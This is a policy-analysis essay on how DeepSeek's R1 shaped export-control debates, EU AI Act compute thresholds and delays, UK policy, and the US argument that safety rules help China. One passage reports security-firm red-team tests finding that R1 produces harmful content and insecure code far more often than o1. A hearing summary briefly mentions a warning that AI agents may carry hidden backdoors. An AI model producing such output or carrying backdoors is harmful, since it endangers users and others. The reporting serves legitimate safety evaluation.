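Nvidia had the most direct interest in looser controls, since it earned billions of dollars in China. It also had a reason to call DeepSeek compliant, since otherwise its banned products had reached a Chinese competitor of its American customers. Anthropic stood to gain from tighter controls, which would deprive its Chinese rivals of chips. Amodei had already called for them a few weeks before R1 became famous, but he thought R1 made the controls "even more existentially important".

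Nvidia and Anthropic had the same interest on one question, which was whether large amounts of computing still mattered. After R1, they and OpenAI issued statements that it did, which Nvidia's customers and the labs' investors needed to believe. Goodrich warned that these statements "may be self-interested and biased", but he gave some weight to Microsoft and Meta keeping to their spending plans. A company that privately thought it needed fewer chips would have had good reason to spend less.

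The think tanks had such ties too. Brookings disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were donors, and said they had not influenced the article. It is hard to say which way the donors' interests would have pushed it, because these companies sell computing abroad but also benefit at home when Nvidia has more chips available. The defenders were also fewer than the number of their publications suggests. Heim co-wrote both the RAND commentary and the article with Huang, and Goodrich was an associate of the CSIS centre whose paper quoted him in support.

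### Evidence that could have decided the matter

A talented Chinese lab that had bought thousands of nearly unrestricted chips would probably have produced a strong model whether or not export controls can work in principle, so R1 was little help in deciding whether they can. It was strong evidence against the 2022 rule but hardly any evidence for or against the 2023 one.

A better test of the 2023 rule would have been a leading Chinese model trained entirely on chips China could still obtain legally, such as the H20 or Huawei's chips. If Chinese labs had kept pace with American ones on such hardware while Blackwell clusters came into use, the argument from delay would have been very hard to maintain. A widening gap would have supported the controls' defenders. Public test scores could mislead in either case because, as Heim and Huang pointed out, American companies keep some of their best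 systems private.

Showing that the controls backfired would require evidence that, after 2022, Chinese labs improved their efficiency faster than labs with plenty of chips. V3 was too close to the existing trend to show this, and American labs had found some of the same techniques without a shortage. Even a clear improvement would have to outweigh the experiments and larger models that Chinese labs had given up for lack of chips.

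Outsiders never got an audited list of DeepSeek's chips and their purchase dates, which would have settled the argument about smuggling and shown how scarce computing power was inside the company. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, before most of the other evidence could exist.

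## How Brussels and London responded, 2025 to 2026

Politicians in Brussels and London talked less about chips than about their own companies and rules. They asked whether R1 gave Europeans a chance to catch up, and whether strict AI laws still made sense. Over the next eighteen months, the European Union postponed part of its AI Act and Britain put off writing an AI law. Officials rarely cited DeepSeek as a reason for either decision. R1 exposed a weakness in one EU rule, a threshold based on computing power, but by April 2026 the European Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

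### Hopes and fears in January 2025

The day after the market fall, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered questions about DeepSeek by saying R1 showed that the race for AI was "far from being over" (*Midday press briefing from 28/01/2025*, 2025). Many Europeans reacted the same way. *DeepSeek shock shows Europe not out of AI race* (Barfield and Fichou, 2025) quotes Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, as saying DeepSeek was "making a mockery" of the idea that the next advance would take a trillion dollars. In The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap* (2025), a French official helping to organise an AI summit in Paris complained that some companies wanted everyone to believe it was "game over", and said the news from China proved them wrong.

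European AI companies were pleased too. Laura Caroli's *DeepSeek: A Problem or an Opportunity for Europe?*, published by CSIS, reports that Mistral, the leading French developer, praised R1 when it announced its own new model on 30 January. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called DeepSeek "China's Mistral" and said it had made extensive use of technology Mistral had published in 2023. Aleph Alpha, a German company that had given up developing leading models, began offering DeepSeek's models to its business customers.

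Mistral stood to benefit from this view because it was short of computing power and had to persuade investors that it could still compete. R1 only partly supports the view. A well-funded European company could have rented enough chips for V3's final training run, but that run depended on earlier experiments and a much larger stock of chips.

Nathalie Smuha of Leuven University told Kroet and Khatsenkova (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a wake up call for Europe’s AI innovators?*, that R1 was a reminder that regulation "does not need to stand in the way of innovation". Her example was the American restriction on chip exports, which is a poor guide to the effects of the AI Act. Being unable to buy the best chips gives a company a reason to use other chips more efficiently, but a duty to test a model or write documentation does not. China's own rules for AI companies would have been a better example,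 because DeepSeek had to follow them while it developed R1.

Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thought European developers could specialise in efficient and trustworthy AI. She also expected EU law to help them, because foreign companies might struggle to comply with it. Claes de Vreese of the University of Amsterdam wanted Europe to compete on data protection and security rather than on speed or size. He cited Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness in support, although Draghi had criticised the AI Act as a burden on innovation.

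Inside the Commission, the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, was worried. Its staff feared that DeepSeek would speed up the global race and lead competitors to compromise on safety so that they could release models sooner. They also listed surveillance by the Chinese government, military uses and misuse by criminals or other malicious actors. These concerns come from an internal document obtained by Bertuzzi (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*, which appeared on 29 January. European officials later told Caroli much the same. They expected R1's success to tempt companies to cut corners on basic safeguards so that they could quickly release similar "mini-models". (The term suits the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 better than R1 itself.)

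Some evidence suggested that R1's safeguards were weak. Caroli cites tests by Enkrypt AI, an American company, which found R1 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful content and 4.5 times more likely to write insecure code. Enkrypt sells AI security, but Cisco and another security company, Adversa, reported similar results. DeepSeek's own researchers rated R1's safety as moderate. The AI Office's greatest fear was that other developers would then do less safety work, and these results do not prove that they did.

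The AI Office and people who wanted lighter rules both believed that R1 had intensified the race, but they drew different conclusions about how strictly the EU should regulate. The AI Office saw a greater need for supervision, while those who wanted lighter rules concluded that Europe could not risk slowing its companies down.

Data protection authorities were the first to act. Within days, Belgium's, France's, Germany's, Ireland's, Italy's and the Netherlands' had asked DeepSeek for information, and Italy blocked the app after finding the company's answers "totally insufficient". DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored users' data in China and did not mention the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. Caroli presumed that any wider restriction would also apply to companies such as Microsoft that offered R1 on their own servers. That is doubtful for a restriction based on data storage in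 China, because copies of R1 run elsewhere send no data to DeepSeek.

### A strong model below the AI Act's threshold

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, applied from 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Under Article 51 (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

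V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens), or about a third of the threshold, by the formula Epoch AI used to check DeepSeek's costs. Of the six operations for each parameter and token, about two are used to compute the model's prediction and four to compute the corrections to its parameters. Including the rest of V3's training and all of R1's, estimated in proportion to chip-hours, hardly changes the total.

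| Calculation | Operations | Percentage of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| V3's main training run | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33 |
| All training of V3 and R1, estimated from chip-hours | 3.6 × 10^24 | 36 |
| V3's main run if every token had used all 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | 596 |

V3's mixture-of-experts design kept it below the threshold. As the last row shows, an ordinary model with as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would have used six times the threshold amount of compute. The design also made the threshold cheap to reach. DeepSeek valued V3's main run at $5.3 million, so a run of 10^25 operations at the same cost per operation would cost about $16 million. Lawmakers had expected the threshold to cover only a handful of providers, but it could exclude a model close to the best in the world and still cover a moderately well-funded start-up.

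Before anyone could apply the Act to R1, the Commission had to decide whether R1 was a new model or only a fine-tuned version of V3. People involved in drafting the Act told Caroli that they had not meant fine-tuning to trigger all the duties. A law firm that trains GPT-4 on its own cases, for example, should only have to document what it changed. If R1 counted as fine-tuning, European start-ups could copy DeepSeek's methods with almost no obligations, but so could everyone else. Caroli recommended treating R1 as a new model, so that similar models would at least have to meet the transparency and copyright rules. She thought this would add little burden for European companies, since they already had to comply with the GDPR.

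The Commission answered the question in guidelines published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the rules began to apply. The guidelines were partly meant to counter companies' complaints about the burden of the Act, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). They treat anything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model, so V3 and R1 count as one. As a rough guide, another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original did.

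Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as training V3, so a European company that did the same would stay far below the limit. This is close to the result Caroli had considered best for European companies, though she preferred the stricter one.

Because its weights are open, R1 may also qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, which frees providers from producing the technical documentation but not from the copyright duties. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, which seems to satisfy the main text of the Act. In an explanatory passage, however, lawmakers denied the exemption to anyone who earns money from a model or uses personal data for purposes other than improving the software. Caroli thought DeepSeek's privacy policy might fail this test. The passage is not directly enforceable, so the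 outcome would depend on how much weight the AI Office gave it.

The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and the Commission can place a model in that group even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. According to *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a model qualifies if technical tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also decide that a model has an equivalent impact, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data and the number of users. Pinsent Masons thought it "highly likely" that officials would consider DeepSeek for designation.

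Designating a model individually takes longer than applying the compute threshold. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance and must notify the AI Office within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. Below that level, officials have to notice a model, collect evidence and make a decision, perhaps after its release. If the weights are public, thousands of people may have copies by then. The Act also gives providers of models on the market before August 2025, including R1, until 2 August 2027 to comply.

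### What the Commission did about the threshold

In the spring of 2025, Regnier acknowledged the problem, telling Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks of what models can do. This was the Commission's most direct reference to DeepSeek in this period as a reason to change its AI rules.

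In the same statement, however, Regnier mentioned that many models had probably already passed 10^25 operations, which was a reason to raise the threshold instead. Raising it would ease the burden on their developers, in line with the Commission's promises to cut red tape, but would leave V3 even further below it. Lowering it to about 3 × 10^24 would cover V3, along with many weaker models whose developers had used their computing less efficiently. No single threshold can solve both problems, so the benchmarks mattered more than the choice of number.

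The Commission's research service sought advice from outside experts, including Lennart Heim, who had argued that R1 did not discredit the American chip controls, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) concluded that the link between training computation and ability had weakened. They still considered computation the best available measure, because developers know it before release and outsiders can check it. They recommended using the threshold only to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models, and reviewing it regularly.

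Erben and colleagues did not blame DeepSeek in particular for the weaker link. In their summary, they mention models such as OpenAI's o1, which use more computing when they answer, as well as training on text written by other models and frequent updates that blur the line between one model and the next. They describe DeepSeek as the only developer of reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training. The threshold would have needed attention even without R1, but R1 made the problem easier to see and measure.

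Progress after that was slow. In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the note is accurate, officials were concentrating on the threshold and postponing the criteria that could catch efficient models like R1. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by 9 April 2026, experts and several EU governments had called for a new threshold but the Commission had not promised one. He expected dozens of models to pass 10^25 within months, which made the rule's covering too many models a more urgent problem than its missing efficient ones.

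### Competitiveness, Paris and the money for AI

The Commission published its Competitiveness Compass on 29 January 2025, two days after the market fall. Von der Leyen had already announced the programme to the European Parliament in November 2024, but R1 gave the Commission a timely illustration for it.

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The Irish Times reported that Macron and von der Leyen used it to argue that Europe could still compete in AI. R1 had made that claim easier to believe, since DeepSeek, another latecomer, had just nearly caught up with OpenAI.

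JD Vance, the American vice-president, gave the most discussed speech. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained about the cost of complying with the GDPR and the EU's rules for online platforms, and said he wanted American AI to remain the world's standard. He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments that export cheap, subsidised technology, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

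Vance did not name DeepSeek, though many in the audience must have thought of it. He demanded that Europe loosen its rules and avoid Chinese technology, and both demands were older than R1. Pinsent Masons notes that several American administrations had objected to European technology rules, and Washington had spent years urging its allies not to buy Chinese 5G equipment. The speech is good evidence that the United States was putting pressure on the AI Act, but it does little to show that R1 was the cause.

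On the day of Vance's speech, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, and promised to cut red tape. Companies and investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative were to provide €150 billion, according to *Europe’s Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* (Lazaro Cabrera, 2025). The Commission set aside €20 billion of the total for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. One such centre would have nearly fifty times as many chips as the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. The Commission planned to spend heavily on scale even though many Europeans had taken R1 as proof that money and scale mattered less than they had feared.

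The same evening, the Commission dropped its proposal for an AI Liability Directive from its 2025 work programme. The 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation in court. Members of the European Parliament and campaign groups protested. The Commission said that it saw no prospect of an agreement on the text, and its explanation did not mention DeepSeek. Vance's speech earlier that day probably did not prompt the withdrawal, because officials prepare an annual work programme over weeks. Earlier American complaints, lobbying by business and the proposal's lack of support among governments could all have influenced them.

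### Simplification of the AI Act

The Commission had also begun a wider campaign to simplify EU law. In a communication that February it promised to examine whether the EU's digital rules suited smaller companies, and it listed the AI Act in a footnote. When it published the AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April, it went further and said it would look at "possible simplification of the AI Act". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said it would not be "harming anyone if we cut some reporting obligations".

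AFP's *Facing US competition, EU suggests loosening AI, data rules* (2025) attributed the change of tone to Trump's return to office and to complaints from European businesses. AFP described the plan as part of an effort to help those businesses keep up with American and Chinese rivals. China was one of two competitors in this account, much as in Draghi's report, and AFP did not mention DeepSeek.

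Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights campaign group, found that the April plan did not propose reopening the AI Act. It offered companies a help desk instead. But in the consultation attached to the plan, the Commission asked companies which rules they found difficult and how it might simplify the Act. OpenAI had already told European policymakers that the breadth of EU regulation was an "existential challenge" to the bloc's future. The EU AI Champions Initiative, whose members were to supply most of InvestAI's money, complained that the Act's unclear risk categories made businesses hesitate to adopt AI. Lazaro Cabrera saw this lobbying as the main pressure on the Act and did not mention DeepSeek either.

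Clotilde Bômont and Tim Rühlig, analysts at the EU's own institute for security studies, thought the Commission had learned too little from R1. In *Challenging US dominance* (2025), they wrote that the April plan appeared to overlook efficient use of computing. They argued that European companies could succeed with models that were "good enough" for particular industrial tasks, without matching the best in the world. They also wanted the EU to keep enforcing strict ethical and security standards. Their advice shows that R1 could support an industrial policy quite different from the Commission's, without weaker rules.

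In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. Its main purpose was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used to select job applicants or to control safety functions in machines. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission said that the technical standards setting out in detail how to comply were late, and that many countries had not yet appointed the authorities and testing bodies the Act required. It also cited competitiveness and several rounds of consultation in which businesses had asked for simpler rules.

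The Commission estimated that its proposal could save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. Even the higher figure is about 0.2 per cent of the €200 billion promised under InvestAI. The estimate excludes any benefit from faster innovation, which the Commission did not try to quantify, but administrative savings of this size could hardly determine whether Europe caught up with the United States or China.

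The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards arrived, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to those built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028.

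The law relaxed the timetable, but lawmakers also scaled back some of the Commission's other proposals. The Commission had wanted to free companies from a general duty to train their staff in using AI, and from registering certain systems they had judged not to be high-risk after all. Parliament and the member states kept weaker versions of both duties. They also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok.

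The 47 introductory paragraphs of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late standards, delays by national authorities and unexpectedly high compliance costs as the lawmakers' reasons. They don't mention DeepSeek, China or even Draghi. The press release on the member states' final vote, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, does give a political history. It starts with the reports by Draghi and by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, then cites a declaration of 8 November 2024 in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". All three documents came out before R1.

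The official reasons may be incomplete, and some politicians may have thought of DeepSeek when they voted. But the delay would have done little to answer a Chinese model, because it covered the use of AI in sensitive areas and left the rules for developers of models like R1 on schedule. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. If DeepSeek had convinced European lawmakers that safety rules for leading models would lose them the AI race, these would have been the natural rules to postpone.

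The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Shortly before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The omnibus gave the office more responsibilities, including supervising many AI products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Commission had estimated that these new tasks alone would need 53 full-time posts. A shortage of evaluators matters especially for models like R1, because the office can regulate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk only after someone has examined it.

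### London

Like Trump, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, took R1 as support for a policy he already had. "When I see what is coming out of DeepSeek it is fantastic," he told The News Agents, a British podcast, in late January 2025. He said that Britain had everything that made Silicon Valley successful, but that nobody had coordinated it, and that the government would now do so. This was the aim of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which he had published two weeks earlier.

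His advice to the public was less enthusiastic. He said people needed to "make their own choices" about the app because the government had not had time to understand it fully, and he called this a good reason for a warning. He pointed out that it had censorship built in, and said he had not downloaded it and did not intend to. Other governments went further, and Bômont and Rühlig list Australia, India and Taiwan among those that banned DeepSeek from government devices.

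The government kept the Action Plan's twentyfold target for public computing capacity after R1's release, though the model might have been a reason to reconsider it, and repeated the target in a plan published that July. Like the Commission, it welcomed an efficient model but continued to buy more chips. Zoi Roupakia, one of the experts quoted in Semafor's *European AI firms encouraged by DeepSeek in scramble to catch up*, said DeepSeek had demonstrated that "AI leadership isn't just about computational scale". Muj Choudhery, co-founder of the British company RocketPhone.ai, saw room for businesses that could do well without huge investments.

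Shortly before the Paris summit, Kyle began to describe competition in AI as a contest between political systems, with Britain and the United States on the same side. He said that "western, liberal, democratic" countries should lead in AI, a phrase that excludes China without naming it. The Action Plan had barely mentioned China. R1 probably contributed to this change, because a Chinese chatbot with built-in censorship had just become one of the most popular apps in the world. But Kyle's new language did not commit him to any particular policy.

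On 11 February, Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries, including China, had supported. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Britain wanted more about the dangers of AI, which was almost the opposite of Vance's complaint. The prime minister's spokesperson denied knowing the American reasons, but some Labour politicians suspected that the government wanted to stay close to Washington, and the joint refusal made that look plausible. China's signature may also have made Britain reluctant, though ministers did not say so.

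Three days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and most of the risks he listed had been part of that work from the start. He presented the new name as a way to protect the public and to help the economy grow by building trust in AI.

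The new name suited the political mood in Washington, where "safety" had become an unpopular word and Trump's supporters regarded work on bias as censorship. Little connects the change with DeepSeek. The body could not force any company to do anything, so renaming it would have done very little to remove an obstacle to competition with China.

Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the promised bill, partly because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Its Labour sources no longer expected a bill before the summer. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.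 The government was then in a long dispute with musicians, writers and members of the House of Lords over the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

According to the same sources, ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, so it was already weeks late when R1 came out. DeepSeek may have made ministers more nervous about regulating an industry they hoped to attract, but Trump's election and the copyright dispute are enough to explain the delay.

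## The argument that safety rules would hand China the lead, 2025

British ministers mostly feared that an AI law would drive away investment. In the United States, opponents of AI laws went further, arguing that rules which slowed American companies would let China take the lead. They had argued this since long before R1. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that year because he found it too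 burdensome for developers, according to the law firm Skadden's note *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

Anyone who rejects a safety rule on these grounds has to accept four premises:

- The American lead is so small that a modest delay could lose it.
- The rule would slow American developers by about that much.
- Chinese developers would not face a comparable delay.
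- Losing the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1, which was good evidence that the American lead was small. It was not evidence that rules slow American developers, because the United States had no law on the safety of advanced models at the time. It also didn't show that Chinese developers work without rules, since DeepSeek had to follow Chinese rules. A model's test scores don't measure how much harm a safety rule would prevent.

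Specialists learned little from R1, even about the size of the American lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. It fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 points on a mathematics test. The best models were getting close to full marks on both tests, which leaves little room for a gap to show, but people who followed such figures had reason to think the lead was small before R1 appeared.

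### OpenAI's submission of 13 March

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI action plan should contain. OpenAI's reply, signed by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, makes the argument about China more fully than almost any other document of that year. Lehane (2025) considered R1 noteworthy as a gauge of the competition with China rather than for its abilities, which he thought were "at best on par with several US models". He concluded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

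Lehane listed four Chinese advantages. China's government could quickly gather data, energy, engineers and money. It could use the Belt and Road Initiative, its foreign infrastructure programme, to press other countries to adopt Chinese AI. It would benefit from "copyright arbitrage", because American labs might have to respect copyrights that Chinese labs would ignore. It would also benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" if American states passed their own AI laws, because these are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies" than with Chinese ones.

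This is a careful version of the premise that Chinese developers escape the rules, because it holds even if China has strict rules of its own. But the same reasoning would count against many other American laws, which foreign companies can also evade more easily than domestic ones can, and few people would repeal all those laws for that reason.

OpenAI proposed a bargain with the federal government. Companies would voluntarily share information about their models' abilities and risks through a "front door" at the Commerce Department, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the federal body Biden had set up to test models. In return, they would get intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability. They would also get preemption, meaning federal policy would override state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Lehane wrote that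 states had already introduced "781 and counting" AI bills that year and that this patchwork could undermine American leadership.

The only state measure Lehane named as an example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. The 781 bills were also only proposals, and they covered many subjects. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, cites a count by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, of 741 pending state bills, and mentions overlapping bills on discrimination by AI in Texas and California. Meyer still thought OpenAI's worry about a patchwork was "not misplaced". In a footnote, Lehane conceded that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the action plan could not have granted it, though it was the most valuable part of the bargain.

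Lehane named DeepSeek seven times in the covering letter but never in the section on preemption, which mentions China once, as a source of economic espionage. The submission used R1 to convey urgency but did not connect it to any particular state law. Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in the document and found that Lehane had invoked the country in every proposal, including those on data centres, government purchases of AI and copyright. Lehane said the proposals came from OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, with an update on copyright. OpenAI had first published the blueprint on 13 January, a week before R1 came out, so R1 mostly gave the company a new reason to ask for things it already wanted.

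### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic had sent its submission a week earlier. According to Abiri, the company also wanted to preserve American dominance and warned about China's work on powerful AI with military uses. But it asked for more federal testing. Just Security, an online law journal, compared the submissions and found that Anthropic wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it a basis in law, so that it could test models for abilities useful in making biological or cyber weapons. Anthropic also wanted agreements with other governments to stop chip smuggling, and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. Just Security lists OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as supporters of preemption, but does not list Anthropic.

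Abiri stresses what the two companies had in common, noting that Anthropic urged the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". The tone was similar, but this was a smaller request than exempting developers from state safety laws, and Anthropic also called for more oversight of the most dangerous abilities. A company could therefore believe that the American lead was small and still want the government to test its models.

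Others used DeepSeek to defend open models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the White House that DeepSeek's openness had made it a preferred choice for many developers in Africa. The center concluded that the United States should keep resisting restrictions on open weights.

### From the DeepSeek hearing to the moratorium

On 8 April a House subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". In his statement to the hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute recalled telling another committee ten months earlier that America was lucky not to face a Chinese "Sputnik moment" yet (Thierer, 2025). He said R1 had now brought one, and that Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus had followed with strong systems in less than two months.

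Thierer then listed eight things America should do to beat China. One was a national framework that "preempts or puts a moratorium on" almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. The others included support for open models, more energy, easier immigration for engineers and more resources for federal agencies to deal with cybersecurity. He ended by warning that "China wins" if "fear-based policies" held back American AI.

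The statement gives good reasons to think China had nearly caught up, but doesn't show that state laws had helped it do so. Thierer feared that hundreds of proposals would become law just as the American lead disappeared. In an essay attached to his testimony, he called the patchwork perhaps the greatest policy threat to American AI innovation.

The other witnesses drew different lessons from the model, according to TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek*. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress wanted money for security, because AI agents could contain hidden backdoors. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University asked for federal research funding and more transparency. Gregory Allen of CSIS wanted the agencies that enforce export controls to be better staffed. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, said the Trump administration's cuts to science agencies were endangering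 American leadership.

A month later Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his announcement, quoted by Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not "saddle" developers with European-style rules. He did not mention DeepSeek in that sentence. At the hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, agreed that "we want to win against China", though Abiri notes that Democrats tended to say well-designed safeguards could help America stay ahead.

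On 21 May Thierer testified again, at a House hearing on state and European AI rules. According to the R Street Institute, he told members that American companies risked being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect" and asked for a moratorium on state regulation. By then legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in four months. In his summary of the testimony, Thierer referred to staying ahead of China but didn't mention DeepSeek, the subject of the hearing six weeks earlier.

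The next day, the House passed an enormous budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The vote is a poor measure of how many members wanted the moratorium, because they were voting on the whole bill. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, although hardly anyone in Congress disputed that America had to beat China, this agreement had not produced a majority for suspending state laws.

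### The Action Plan and the December order

Three weeks later the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). According to Transformer, it called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI regulation, building infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. Its opening line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, without naming an opponent. Trump had ordered the plan before the market fall, so R1 could have affected the plan's urgency more than its direction.

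State legislators kept pursuing AI safety rules. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified three important bills, in California, New York and Michigan, that would require major developers to publish their safety and security plans. California's governor signed that state's bill, SB 53, in September.

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, as OpenAI had acknowledged in its March footnote, so the administration needed Congress or the courts. Andreessen Horowitz had already set out one possible legal argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine bars states from unduly burdening trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. The firm thought some state AI proposals might impose such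 a burden, though it acknowledged that the Supreme Court had recently narrowed the doctrine.

The order did not remove the uncertainty that companies had complained about. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warned that some state laws might face a challenge under it and that their future was unclear. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act the same month.

### What slowed American developers?

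The United States had few AI safety rules in early 2025 that could have been eroding its lead. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and China had closed most of the gap in test scores before any American AI safety statute took effect. California's SB 53, which Wharton's *SB 53* calls the country's "first statute focused squarely on AI safety", became law eight months after R1 appeared. Colorado had passed a broader AI law in 2024, but Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that it was not due to take effect until June 2026.

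Defenders of the argument can answer that they meant future laws. The important question is then the likely cost of those laws, which people could only estimate in 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander considered bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require large companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that do such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work and compared this with $25 billion to $75 billion for training a future model, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost.

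People at AI labs told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for stricter rules that might follow, such as outside audits. He calculated that if American companies could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, they could still train one 9.8 times as large under such laws.

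His figures are rough and depend on the opinions of a few unnamed people, and he supports safety regulation himself. A delay can also do more harm than its dollar cost suggests. But the conclusion would change only if the estimate were badly wrong. One per cent of a year's work is less than four days, whereas Sacks, a strong opponent of safety rules, put the American lead at three to six months.

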